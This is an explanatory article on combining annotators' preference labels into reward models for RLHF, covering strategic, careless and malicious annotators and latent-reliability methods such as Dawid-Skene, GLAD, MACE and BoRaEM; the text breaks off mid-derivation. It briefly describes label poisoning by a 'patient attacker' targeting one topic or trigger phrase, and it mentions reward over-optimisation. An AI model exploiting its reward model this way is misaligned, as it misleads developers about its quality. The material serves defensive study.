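# Aggregating human feedback for reward models when annotators are strategic or adversarial

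## How human judgements become a reward model, and how annotators can distort it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs. It suits goals that are easier to recognise than to define. For example, nobody has a formula for a helpful answer, but most people can pick the more helpful of two answers. OpenAI made the method famous with ChatGPT in 2022, and developers of large language models still use it to shape how their systems write, help and refuse.

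The people who make these judgements are called annotators. Most are paid, and many work for data vendors that the developer hires. They differ in care, taste and motive. Aggregation is the problem of combining their judgements into one training signal, usually without an answer key to check them against. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook he was still revising in September 2026, estimates that a fairly small contract for such data costs around $500,000. He reports that AI-written judgements do about as well as human ones in academic comparisons, but that the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

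### From two responses to a score

Training data for a reward model starts with a prompt and two responses to it. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2024) quotes an example from MultiPref, a public dataset of such comparisons. The prompt is a question about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. Response A discusses the factors to consider in 356 words, while Response B says in 53 words that it depends on the person. An annotator reads both and picks one, and that choice is a preference label. Some interfaces also have annotators rate the strength of their preference, from "A much better" to "B much better", but developers commonly reduce the rating to A or B before training.

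A reward model turns many such labels into a score for any response, including responses no human has seen. Developers usually build it from a language model, adding one layer that converts a prompt x and a response y into a single number, r(x, y). Fitting it takes a rule that links scores to choices. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A preferred to B | x) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

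Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten to every score changes nothing. Training then adjusts the reward model's parameters to shrink the average, over all labelled pairs, of

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

which amounts to looking for the scores that make the observed labels most probable.

The formula does not include who gave the label. Suppose 100 annotators judge the necklace pair and 66 choose the long answer. The average loss on this pair is −0.66 log σ(d) − 0.34 log σ(−d), where d is the score gap between A and B. Its slope is σ(d) − 0.66, so the loss is lowest where σ(d) = 0.66, which gives d = ln(0.66/0.34) ≈ 0.66. (The gap matches the share here by coincidence. A share of 80% gives a gap of 1.39.) A real reward model uses one set of parameters for every pair, so it only approximates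 this value.

Very different crowds can produce that 0.66. Everyone might lean mildly towards A and pick it two times in three, or 66 people might firmly want the detail and 34 firmly want brevity. Half the crowd might have flipped coins while the other half chose A 82% of the time, or all 100 might have thought A better and 34 lied. The pooled labels and the fitted gap are the same in each case. If the developer takes a majority vote first, as many do, the 66% becomes 100%, and a larger gap always fits that pair better. Only the other pairs and the limits on training then keep the gap from growing.

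Next comes the language model itself. It writes responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifts the language model's parameters so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The score is only a stand-in for what people want, and a language model trained too hard against it ends up with responses that score well and read badly. Developers therefore charge a price for drifting away from the starting model:

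maximise the average of r(x, y), minus β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the language model in training, π_ref is its starting point, KL measures how far apart their output probabilities are, and β sets how heavily that difference is penalised. The exact solution multiplies the starting probability of each response by e^(r/β) and rescales. A reward gap of 0.66 thus multiplies the odds of A over B by about 1.9 when β is 1, and by about 760 when β is 0.1, so a two-to-one split among annotators can become near-certainty in the trained model. Direct preference optimisation, a popular alternative, skips the separate reward model and trains the language model on the pairs directly, but it uses the same labels and has the same problems with them.

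### Kinds of annotator

*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from an ideal annotator, whose label is the honest preference of one person drawn at random from the population. If a share p of the population prefers A to B, the ideal annotator chooses A with probability p and B otherwise. Real annotators depart from this in several ways, which affect the labels differently.

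Careless annotators mean well, but they tire, misread the prompt or misunderstand the instructions. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining preferences, compares them to doctors, whose prescribing shifts over the day as they tire. Lapses of attention cause errors in no consistent direction and do most harm on close pairs, where a small lapse is enough to change the answer. But an annotator who misunderstands the guidelines, for example by believing they favour length, will err in the same direction all day.

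An effort-saving annotator wants the same pay for less work. Liu and colleagues model this person as judging a fraction η of the pairs with care and flipping a coin on the rest, so that

P(label is A) = ½ + η(p − ½)

When annotators flip a coin instead of reading, the labels for every pair move towards fifty-fifty. If 82% of people honestly prefer the long necklace answer and annotators read only half the pairs, A gets 66% of the labels and the fitted reward gap falls from 1.52 to 0.66. Annotators can also save effort by always clicking the left-hand response, always picking the longer one, or pasting in an AI's answer, and each habit leaves a different pattern in the labels. Always clicking left, for instance, moves the average preference away from zero. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a dataset from the chipmaker NVIDIA, report an average of −0.003 on a scale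 from −3 to 3, which makes it unlikely that many more annotators always clicked one side than the other.

*Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) proposes showing ordinary chatbot users, who are unpaid and unsupervised, responses from a strong model and a weak one to detect those who choose at random. Attentive users should favour the strong model, while casual ones should split evenly. In the paper's example, a user who picks the strong model 60% of the time may be fully attentive and find the two models nearly equal, or may be attentive a fifth of the time and find the strong model always better. Both explanations predict the same labels, so telling them apart requires outside knowledge of how much better the strong model is, which Cai and Li suggest getting from a few tens of expert judgements. The same ambiguity between weak preference and low effort arises whenever someone infers reliability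 from labels alone.

Other annotators care more about making the trained model favour their politics, language or taste in prose than about the pay. Liu and colleagues contrast their coin-flipping annotators with those in Hao and Duan's model, where annotators misreport how strongly they prefer a response to pull the combined result their way. Such annotators can label most pairs honestly and distort only the labels on topics they care about. On a single A-or-B choice, someone who sincerely prefers A has nothing to exaggerate. Misreporting can help them when the interface records strength of preference, when the question is about something other than taste ("which answer is more accurate?"), or when a label on one pair shifts the reward model's scores on others.

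Effort-savers and steerers are both strategic annotators. They choose labels to gain something, so changing their incentives may change their behaviour. A malicious, or adversarial, annotator wants to damage the result and may not respond to any payment. Suppose ten of the 66 people who favour the long answer turn malicious and pick B. The split becomes 56 to 44 and the gap drops from 0.66 to 0.24. If the same ten had chosen at random, the expected gap would have been 0.45. Reversing every label is a clumsy attack because an annotator who is nearly always wrong is easy to spot, and their labels become useful once they are reversed again. A patient attacker labels honestly except on one topic or trigger phrase, and poisoning experiments simulate this kind of attack.

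Any of these people can also collude. A group may agree on its labels, one person may run several accounts, or strangers may copy the same source without communicating. Their labels then match more often than independent labels would, including on mistakes. When annotators split 66 to 34 on a pair, two independent annotators agree 55% of the time (0.66² + 0.34²), so a ring that agrees on every such pair should stand out. But a group of people who sincerely share an unusual taste will stand out too. Without an answer key, agreement is most of the evidence that a label is right, so faked agreement is the hardest of these distortions to deal with.

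### How much annotators disagree

Several groups have measured how often annotators disagree, though nobody can measure their motives. In MultiPref, where four annotators judged each of 10,000 pairs, Zhang and colleagues found opposed preferences on 39% of pairs, leaving out those where everyone reported a tie or only a slight preference. In HelpSteer2, an NVIDIA dataset of 12,000 pairs with three to five annotators each, the figure was 24%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was low in both datasets, at 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

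Other teams report higher agreement. *TaP* (2025) reports that human annotators agreed with one another on nearly 80% of 300 sampled pairs, and gives a range of 60% to 75% for comparison. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) cites 63% agreement for Anthropic's early annotators. If every pair divided annotators in the same proportion, 63% agreement would mean a split of about 75 to 25, and 80% agreement a split of about 89 to 11.

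The high agreement scores depend partly on how the teams collected and filtered their annotations. Wang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.890 for HelpSteer3-Preference, but they first kept only the three most similar annotations for each pair, then discarded pairs where even those three differed widely. Much of that agreement therefore comes from the filtering. *Omni-Reward* (2025) reports a Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure, of 0.701 from a small group of PhD students who were given written criteria for every comparison. It still removed 15% of its samples because the annotators could not agree on a winner.

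People also disagree with themselves. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten participants repeat 75 comparisons after three days, and they chose the same response 68.0% of the time. The rate was 58.6% for comparisons where they had first called one response only slightly better. Ten people is a very small sample. Still, a person who picks their usual side 80% of the time will match their own earlier answer 68% of the time, and two people with identical tastes and the same inconsistency will also agree with each other only 68% of the time. Much of the measured disagreement between annotators may therefore involve no difference in values.

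In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for this wavering in two larger datasets with scores out of 100: PRISM, where people rate chatbot responses, and PluriHarms, where they rate how harmful prompts are. When one annotator had scored two very similar items, the scores differed by 15 points or more in 19.9% of cases in PRISM and 35.7% in PluriHarms. The PluriHarms figure overstates the wavering because several of the matched prompts differed in harmfulness, but on the prompts that meant the same thing, 29% of ratings still differed by more than 15 points. One PRISM annotator scored the same exchange, "Hello" and a stock greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

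It's hard to call that an error, because it's hard to say what the right score for a greeting would be. Ghafouri and colleagues think many labels record no preference whatever: the interface demanded an answer and the annotator supplied one. The inconsistency persisted among people who passed attention checks, so laziness doesn't explain all of it, yet in the data an honest annotator with no opinion looks just like a coin-flipper. Nor does the wavering cancel out. The more consistent half of PluriHarms annotators rated content about 13 points more harmful than the rest, and dropping the inconsistent ones reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. (Part of this may be arithmetic. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to waver.)

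Liu and colleagues cite noise rates above 20% in many preference datasets. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, a training method for noisy labels, cite work by Gao and colleagues suggesting that 20% to 40% of pairs may be corrupted or inconsistent, and that a ten-point rise in noise can lower a model's results in head-to-head comparisons by tens of points. These rates assume that each pair has a correct label. But when Zhang and colleagues read samples of the divided pairs, they traced over 75% of the disagreements at least partly to matters like length, complexity or an ambiguous prompt. Response errors that some annotators missed or forgave contributed to only 14% of the disagreements from MultiPref and 24% of those from HelpSteer2.

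### One right answer, or a divided population

So are the 34 people who preferred the short necklace answer noise? It depends on what the developer wants the labels for.

One aim of aggregation is to recover a single correct answer. Cao and colleagues adopt this aim explicitly. They assume that every pair has a "noise-free preference", which each annotator reports correctly with their own probability. Under that assumption, disagreement is a sign of error, and it makes sense to identify the less accurate annotators and give their labels less weight. This approach is surely right for a question about a drug dose.

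The other aim is to represent a population that disagrees. Cai and Li define p as the proportion of all people who prefer A, so the 34% are part of the quantity to be estimated. An ordinary reward model does this badly. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry models on MultiPref and HelpSteer2 and found them about as decisive on pairs where annotators disagreed as on pairs where they agreed, even when they trained on every individual label instead of the majority vote.

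Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples from five countries, on everyday chatbot prompts with responses written to reflect different values, such as religious and secular ones. Preferences varied widely within every country, and the English responses of 21 leading language models matched only 41% of these preferences. The team then released a dataset of 233,319 comparisons. More than 2,500 of its sets of responses were each judged by at least ten annotators, because collecting one label per pair cannot reveal disagreement.

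Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, finds three reasons in the literature for a developer to give weight to an annotator's judgement. Annotators may serve as an extension of the designers, applying the designers' preferences to cases the designers have no time for. They may provide evidence, either about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they may have authority, as a representative sample of the public whose decision counts because of who they are.

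Published projects use similar methods but give annotators different roles. For InstructGPT, the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences", and they screened out most applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time, so the annotators served as an extension of the researchers' own judgement. In the same year, Anthropic's researchers let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not filter them by agreement, which Coyne reads as a search for evidence. Authority is the most demanding role. Coyne concedes that a lone contractor has no standing to decide anything for the public. The annotators would have to be a random or representative sample, which few paid workforces are, and the developer would have to consent to be bound by their decisions.

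Who has made a mistake on the necklace pair depends on which of these roles the annotators have. Under extension, if the designers like short answers, the 66 are wrong and the 34 are right. If annotators are witnesses to community taste, nobody who answered sincerely has erred, and the mistake would be the developer's, for recording 66% as 100% or sampling the wrong people. Under authority, a majority vote may be a fair way to settle the matter, but it doesn't show that the minority misjudged anything. A steering annotator, who labels with the resulting model in mind, contaminates the data when the developer is seeking facts. But if the developer has asked the public how the model should behave, that annotator is answering the question, and does something wrong only by misstating their own judgement.

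Quality checks depend on the same assumptions. Coyne argues that testing annotators against answers the designers already hold fits extension, and that measuring agreement between annotators fits extension or evidence about facts. He advises against both checks for evidence about community views and for authority, since there is no reason to expect people to agree. Wang and colleagues dropped high-disagreement pairs because they considered the task "overly subjective" or thought annotators had missed something important. Discarding both kinds of pair is reasonable if the aim is to find one right answer, but if the aim is to represent a population, it removes the pairs that show where people disagree, and perhaps the minority's views with them.

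Labelling at random is an error on all of these readings, but sincere dissent is an error on only some of them, and most real datasets mix questions that call for different readings. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) sorted its human-checked labels into objective and subjective ones and concluded that some preferences are "inherently ill-defined or non-universal". Coyne would apply a different reading to each kind of question: evidence about facts for a medication dose, evidence about community standards for offensive language, extension for the chatbot's tone, and authority for whether it should take a stance on a disputed election. An annotator may meet all four kinds in a single shift, and a single reliability score would count an unpopular taste in tone as an error along with a wrong dose.

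## Estimating each annotator's reliability without knowing the right answers

When a question has one right answer, like the question about a drug dose, a developer with an answer key could mark each annotator's work. Without a key, the problem looks circular, because the developer has to know whom to trust to find the right answers but needs those answers to judge whom to trust. Dawid and Skene (1979) addressed this problem in medicine in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. They estimated the error rates of the people who fill in patient records together with the patients' true responses, which nobody knew. Most later latent-annotator models, which infer unseen correct labels and annotators' reliability from the same data, build on their model.

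### The Dawid-Skene model

In the Dawid-Skene model every item has a true label that nobody sees. For a pair of responses the label is A or B, though the model allows any number of categories. Each annotator has a confusion matrix, a table with a row for each true label and a column for each label the annotator might give. Someone who is right 90% of the time when A is better, but only 70% of the time when B is better, has the rows (0.9, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.7). The model also assumes that annotators err independently: once the true label is fixed, one annotator's mistake makes another's no more likely. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible truth:

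P(truth is k | labels) ∝ w(k) × C₁(k, ℓ₁) × C₂(k, ℓ₂) × …

Here w(k) is the share of items whose true label is k, and Cⱼ(k, ℓⱼ) is the probability that annotator j gives the label ℓⱼ when the true label is k.

*The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) gives an example where accounting for category frequencies and annotators' error rates reverses a majority vote. Category 1 covers 20% of items and category 2 covers 80%. Two annotators choose category 1 and a third chooses category 2. Multiplying each category's share by the probability of each annotator's label given that category yields 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.00975 for category 1 and 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.0768 for category 2, so category 1 wins the vote but has a probability of only 11%. Its rarity explains part of this, but with equal shares its probability would still be only 34%, because the two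 annotators who chose category 1 often choose it by mistake, while the third rarely misses it.

An annotator who picks the left-hand response 90% of the time, regardless of which answer is correct, has a confusion matrix with two identical rows. Their label multiplies the products for both possible answers by the same number, so it cancels out.

### Two rounds by hand

The data do not include the confusion matrices or the shares w(k). Dawid and Skene estimated them with expectation-maximization (EM), an algorithm that starts from a guess at the answers, such as the majority vote, and then alternates two steps. The M-step takes the current answers as given and re-estimates each annotator's error rates. The E-step takes those error rates as given and recalculates the probability of each answer. An item that is 60% likely to be A counts in the next M-step as 0.6 of an A item and 0.4 of a B item:

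Cⱼ(k, ℓ) = (sum of P(truth is k) over the items that j labelled ℓ) / (sum of P(truth is k) over all items that j labelled)

The arithmetic is shorter if each annotator has a single accuracy p, whichever answer is right, and if answers A and B are right equally often. Suppose that for each of ten pairs of answers, Ada, Ben and Cy judge which is more accurate. All three agree on five pairs. Ben alone differs on two, Cy alone on two, and Ada alone on one.

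In round 1, Ada matches the majority on nine pairs out of ten, and Ben and Cy on eight each, so their estimated accuracies start at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8. On the pair where Ada disagrees with the other two, the labels have probability 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.036 if Ada is right, and 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.064 if Ben and Cy are right, so Ada's answer has a 36% chance of being correct. By the same calculation, the majority answer has a 90% chance of being correct where Ben or Cy disagrees with the other two, and a 99.3% chance where all three agree.

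In round 2, Ada's new accuracy is the average chance that Ada's labels are right, (5 × 0.993 + 4 × 0.9 + 0.36) / 10 = 0.893. Ben's is (5 × 0.993 + 2 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.1 + 0.64) / 10 = 0.761, and Cy's is the same. On the disputed pair, the weight for Ada's answer is now 0.893 × 0.239² = 0.051, and the weight for Ben and Cy's is 0.107 × 0.761² = 0.062. The chance that Ada's answer is right therefore rises from 36% to 45%.

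| | Majority vote | Round 1 | Round 2 | After many rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada's accuracy | – | 90% | 89% | 95% |
| Ben's and Cy's accuracy | – | 80% | 76% | 72% |
| Chance that Ada is right when alone | 0% | 36% | 45% | 72% |

The probability assigned to Ada's answer passes 50% in the fourth round and ends at 72%, even though the majority chose the other answer. This happens because of how the annotators answered the other nine pairs. Ben and Cy each agree with Ada on seven of the ten pairs but with each other on only six, as we would expect if Ada were accurate and the other two were less so.

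Dawid and Skene called EM "slow but sure". It is slow here, and whether it finds the best solution depends on where it starts. *Spectral Methods meet EM* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2014) notes that each round makes the observed labels more probable under the model, but that the algorithm can settle on a solution that is only better than those close to it. The paper calculates a starting point from the way three groups of annotators agree, and proves that a single round of EM from there comes close to the best achievable accuracy. A cruder remedy is to run EM from many random starting points and keep the best result.

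### How much each vote counts

On Ada's disputed pair, the odds in round 1 were 0.9/0.1 for Ada against (0.8/0.2) × (0.8/0.2) for the other two, or 9 against 16. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a weighted vote, 2.20 for Ada's answer and 1.39 + 1.39 against it. In general an annotator with accuracy p adds this much to the side they choose:

weight = ln(p / (1 − p))

An annotator with 50% accuracy gets a weight of 0, one with 60% gets 0.41, and one with 90% gets 2.20, so one annotator at 90% outvotes five at 60%, but not six. Below 50%, the weight is negative. An annotator who is right 10% of the time has a weight of −2.20, so their vote for A counts as much as a vote for B from an annotator with 90% accuracy.

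Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, trace the rule to Nitzan and Paroush in 1982. Bonald and Combes (2016), in *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing*, prove that no other rule makes fewer errors when the accuracies are known and the errors are independent. In practice, though, the accuracies are estimated, and an annotator who happens to match the inferred answer on all ten items gets an estimated accuracy of 100% and an infinite weight, which overrules everyone else. Passonneau and Carpenter therefore add small imaginary counts to each cell of the confusion matrix. Adding one right answer and one wrong one would change ten out of ten to eleven out of twelve and reduce the weight from infinity to 2.40.

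### Adding difficulty and spamming

A single accuracy takes no account of how hard an item is. Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues (2009), in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, added difficulty in a model called GLAD:

P(annotator is right) = σ(a × e)

Here a is the annotator's skill, e is how easy the item is (always above zero), and σ is the same curve as in the Bradley-Terry model. On a very hard item, e is close to zero and everyone is close to guessing. Skill is negative for an annotator who tends to choose the wrong answer, either out of malice or because they misread the instructions. The product a × e is also the weight of the vote, so votes count for more on easy items, and a mistake on a hard item lowers an annotator's estimated skill less.

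In a simulation with 50 labelers and equal numbers of easy and hard images, GLAD mislabelled 4.5% of images, against 8.4% for Dawid-Skene and 11.2% for majority vote. (The paper reports 25 good labelers for every bad one, but majority vote would almost never be wrong with such a crowd. The error rates fit the reverse ratio, one good labeler for every 25 bad ones.) The researchers then had 20 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, sort 160 photographs into genuine and merely social smiles. GLAD agreed with certified experts on 78% of the photographs, and majority vote on 72%. When the researchers added up to 750 labels from simulated adversaries, GLAD detected that these labels were reversed and flipped them back, while the accuracy of majority vote fell steeply. The 3,572 real labels still far outnumbered the false ones.

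Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE*, modelled effort instead of skill. In MACE, an annotator tries with probability c and then always gives the right answer. Otherwise they are spamming, and draw a label from a personal pattern s that has nothing to do with the item:

P(label ℓ | truth k) = c × [1 if ℓ = k, otherwise 0] + (1 − c) × s(ℓ)

An annotator who tries 60% of the time and otherwise clicks left nine times in ten is right on 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 96% of pairs where the left response is better, and on 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 64% of the others. The coin-flipping annotator of Liu and colleagues is similar but picks left and right equally often when not trying. MACE also differs in assuming that careful work is never wrong. Hovy and colleagues grant that this is unrealistic, but it keeps the model small. With five categories, MACE needs five numbers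 per annotator, while a full confusion matrix needs twenty. Because c cannot fall below zero, MACE never counts a vote in reverse, so it ignores a consistent liar whose votes GLAD would reverse and use.

On a Mechanical Turk dataset about whether one sentence implies another, MACE recovered 93% of the expert labels, compared with 90% for majority vote. It beat majority vote by one point on a second dataset and did not improve on it on a third. MACE did better at rating the annotators. Across the three datasets, estimates of c from a version with priors correlated at 0.90 or 0.91 with annotators' true accuracy, while the correlations for each annotator's average Cohen's kappa with the others were 0.70, 0.80 and 0.13. Because of these results, other researchers have used c to remove suspected spammers, which can also remove annotators who sincerely disagree.

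Recent Bayesian versions combine these ideas and report a range of plausible values instead of one best estimate. *Hierarchical Bayesian Crowdsourcing with Item Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) gives each annotator a separate accuracy for each true answer. It also gives each item a difficulty, a discrimination (how sharply success depends on skill) and a chance of a lucky guess. The model was tested on about 4,000 dental X-rays read by five dentists and on a set of Mechanical Turk labels. In both cases, Dawid-Skene predicted more evenly split votes than people had cast, and a version with difficulty but no guessing predicted unseen ratings best. In a separate simulation, training a classifier on the inferred probabilities worked much better than training it on the single likeliest label, which is a reason not to treat a 66% vote as 100%. For graded answers such as "A much better",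 the earlier *Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data* (Lakshminarayanan and Teh, 2013) presents a model that includes expertise, difficulty and spamming and respects the order of the grades.

### The mirror image

Agreement rates alone can recover the accuracies of Ada, Ben and Cy, with no rounds of guessing. Write r = 2p − 1, which runs from −1 for always wrong, through 0 for guessing, to 1 for always right. Bonald and Combes show that for two independent annotators, the rate of agreement minus the rate of disagreement equals the product of their two r values. Ada and Ben agree on 70% of pairs, which gives 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Ada and Cy also give 0.4, while Ben and Cy give 0.2. Therefore

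r(Ada)² = (0.4 × 0.4) / 0.2 = 0.8

and r(Ada) = 0.894, an accuracy of 95%, the same value that EM reaches. But −0.894 solves the equation too. In that mirror-image solution Ada is right 5% of the time, Ben and Cy are right 28% of the time, and the true answer to every pair is the opposite one. Both solutions give every possible set of labels exactly the same probability, so collecting more labels will never show which is true.

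Choosing between them requires an assumption from outside the data. Bonald and Combes require at least three annotators who do better or worse than guessing, and r values that add up to more than zero. The second requirement, the reliable-majority condition, can hold even when most annotators do worse than guessing. Two annotators who are right 95% of the time and three who are right 30% of the time satisfy it, since 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.4 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.6. An expert who is right 90% of the time and two people who misunderstood the task and are right 20% of the time do not (0.8 − 0.6 − 0.6 = −0.4). The method would then rate the two confused annotators at 80% and the expert at 10%, and would count the expert's votes in reverse, and no one could detect the mistake from the labels alone.

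Other models impose the same condition in different ways. Zhang, Chen and colleagues assume that within each of their three groups, the average chance of the correct label is higher than that of any particular wrong label. Whitehill and colleagues use a prior that makes negative skill unlikely, and Han and colleagues assume that no annotators are adversarial. The assumption seems safe enough for ordinary paid work. Passonneau and Carpenter found no sign of adversarial labelling in any dataset they had collected, but they warn that with too many adversaries the model "cannot separate the truth from the lies".

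Known answers can replace the assumption. If Ada gets one known-answer item right, that favours the correct solution over its mirror image by about 18 to 1, because she would do so 95% of the time under the correct solution and 5% under the mirror image. Whitehill and colleagues let the user fix the answers to such items throughout the calculation, which also makes the other estimates more precise.

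Known answers matter even more when there are only two annotators, because their agreement rate determines only the product of their r values. A pair who agree 74% of the time might be 80% and 90% accurate, or 74% and 100%. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applied Dawid-Skene to two AI classifiers, using 400 human-labelled examples to set the starting values and a prior that favoured correct labels.

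### When the assumptions fail

*Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls independence the key assumption of the Dawid-Skene model, and describes the model as a simplification that has proved very useful. Suppose three annotators are each 70% accurate, but the same training has given them the same habits, so their labels always match. Together they provide only as much evidence as one label, but the formula multiplies their odds, (0.7/0.3)³ = 12.7, which gives 93% confidence. EM makes this worse because their perfect agreement pushes its estimates of their accuracy towards 100%.

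Recruiting more annotators may not help if their errors are correlated. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) studies AI judges, which share training data and therefore blind spots. The paper proves that even when every judge is better than chance, the judges can still agree on the wrong answer for a fixed fraction of items. A method that assumes independence treats each lopsided vote as near-proof, so its error rate never falls below a certain level however many judges vote. A rule that models the correlations can bring the error rate towards zero. Annotators who all paste in the same AI's answer are correlated in the same way, and people who coordinate on purpose can exploit this weakness.

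The assumption of one true answer fails on matters of taste. If 66 annotators always prefer detailed answers and 34 always prefer short ones, the model fits the data best by treating the 66 as always right and the 34 as always wrong. The log-odds rule then counts the 34 votes for short answers as votes for detailed ones. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, observe that such methods come from settings where any departure from a single truth is noise. The model also returns a "true" label when annotators had no preference, which Ghafouri and colleagues suspect is common.

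These methods also assume that an annotator is equally reliable on every item, but reliability varies with the subject. Liao, Kar and Fidler (2021), in *Towards Good Practices for Efficiently Annotating Large-Scale Image Classification Datasets*, found that Mechanical Turk workers averaged 76% accuracy on pictures of everyday goods and 43% on dog breeds. Workers also tended to confuse particular categories with each other, so simulations with evenly spread errors make aggregation look better than it is. The patient attacker, who labels honestly except on one topic, benefits from the same assumption. Someone who is 90% accurate but reverses their judgement on a chosen 5% of pairs has an overall accuracy of 86% and so gets a weight of 1.82, even though their labels on the chosen topic should have a weight of −2.20.

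Finally, annotators must label enough of the same items for their agreement to be informative about their reliability. In the ten-pair example, changing Ada's label on one unanimous pair makes the estimated accuracy 72% for all three annotators, and the disputed pair goes back to the majority's label. Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, measured the effect with five AI judges rating news summaries. On 1,600 summaries, Dawid-Skene's scores had a rank correlation of 0.555 with human ratings, against 0.521 for a plain average. On samples of 50 summaries, Dawid-Skene had almost no advantage, at 0.529 against 0.526. GLAD and MACE, which have fewer numbers to estimate, did better on these small samples, at 0.543 and 0.546. A choice between A and B requires only two numbers per annotator, so the problem should be milder there than on a five-point scale.

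Preference data are often very sparse, however. If each annotator labels a random 5% of 10,000 pairs, any two annotators share only about 25 pairs. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) applies this kind of iterative estimation to preference data in which several annotators judged the same comparison. When each pair has only one label, an annotator's reliability has to be estimated another way, such as by comparing their labels with a reward model's predictions based on other pairs.

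## Learning the reward and the annotators' reliability together

Even when annotators never judge the same pair, their labels all train the same reward model. Several methods therefore add a reliability parameter for each annotator to the Bradley-Terry formula and fit these parameters along with the rewards.

### Two ways to put an annotator into the formula

Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, wanted to rank a collection of documents or images from comparisons by crowd workers of uneven quality. Their model, Crowd-BT, assumes that annotators report the label the Bradley-Terry model would produce with probability q, and the opposite label otherwise:

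P(annotator picks A) = q × σ(d) + (1 − q) × σ(−d)

Here d is the reward of A minus the reward of B. This is a correctness channel, because q describes how often the right label gets through. The alternative is to multiply the gap by a trust value α, which can be negative:

P(annotator picks A) = σ(α × d)

The second formula has the same form as GLAD, Whitehill and colleagues' model of skill and difficulty, with the reward gap in place of the item's easiness. The table compares the two formulas on a pair where A's reward is higher by 2 and on a more obvious pair where it is higher by 6.

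| Annotator | Setting | Picks A when d = 2 | Picks A when d = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | q = 1 or α = 1 | 88.1% | 99.8% |
| Random | q = 0.5 or α = 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Reversed | q = 0 or α = −1 | 11.9% | 0.2% |
| Slips one time in ten | q = 0.9 | 80.5% | 89.8% |
| Has blunt judgement | α = 0.71 | 80.5% | 98.6% |

The formulas are identical for the first three annotators. Both ignore the random annotator's labels and count the reversed annotator's vote for B as a vote for A. For annotators in between, the better choice depends on the kind of mistake they make. The correctness channel suits someone who misclicks, since a misclick is as likely on an obvious pair as on a close one. If someone struggles to tell similar responses apart but rarely gets an obvious pair wrong, signed trust fits better.

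The choice also affects how easily a label can correct the reward model. Suppose the model wrongly scores A 6 points above B, and an honest annotator picks B. With α at 0.71, the loss gradient that shrinks the gap has a magnitude of 0.70. With q at 0.9, the magnitude is only 0.02, because under that formula such a surprising label is probably a slip. At a gap of 2, the magnitudes are 0.57 and 0.43. The correctness channel therefore protects well against misclicks, but honest annotators can do little to correct a reward model that is confidently wrong.

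### BoRaEM and its convergence result

*Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses signed trust, with α between −1 and 1, and fits it with the BoRaEM algorithm. As in Crowd-BT, every item has its own reward. The model multiplies trusts by rewards inside σ, so there is no direct formula for their best values.

BoRaEM gets round part of this with a statistical device called Pólya-Gamma augmentation. It attaches a hidden random number ω to each comparison, with a distribution chosen so that averaging over ω gives back σ exactly. For any fixed ω, the log-probability of a comparison is a quadratic:

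½z − ½ωz², where z = α × (reward of the chosen item − reward of the rejected item)

The algorithm then alternates two steps, as Dawid and Skene's does. The E-step replaces each ω with its expected value, κ = tanh(z/2) / (2z), which is ¼ when z is zero and falls as z grows in either direction. The M-step finds the trusts and rewards that maximise the sum of the quadratics. If the rewards are held fixed, each worker's trust has a simple solution:

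α = (sum of gaps) / (2 × sum of κ × gap²)

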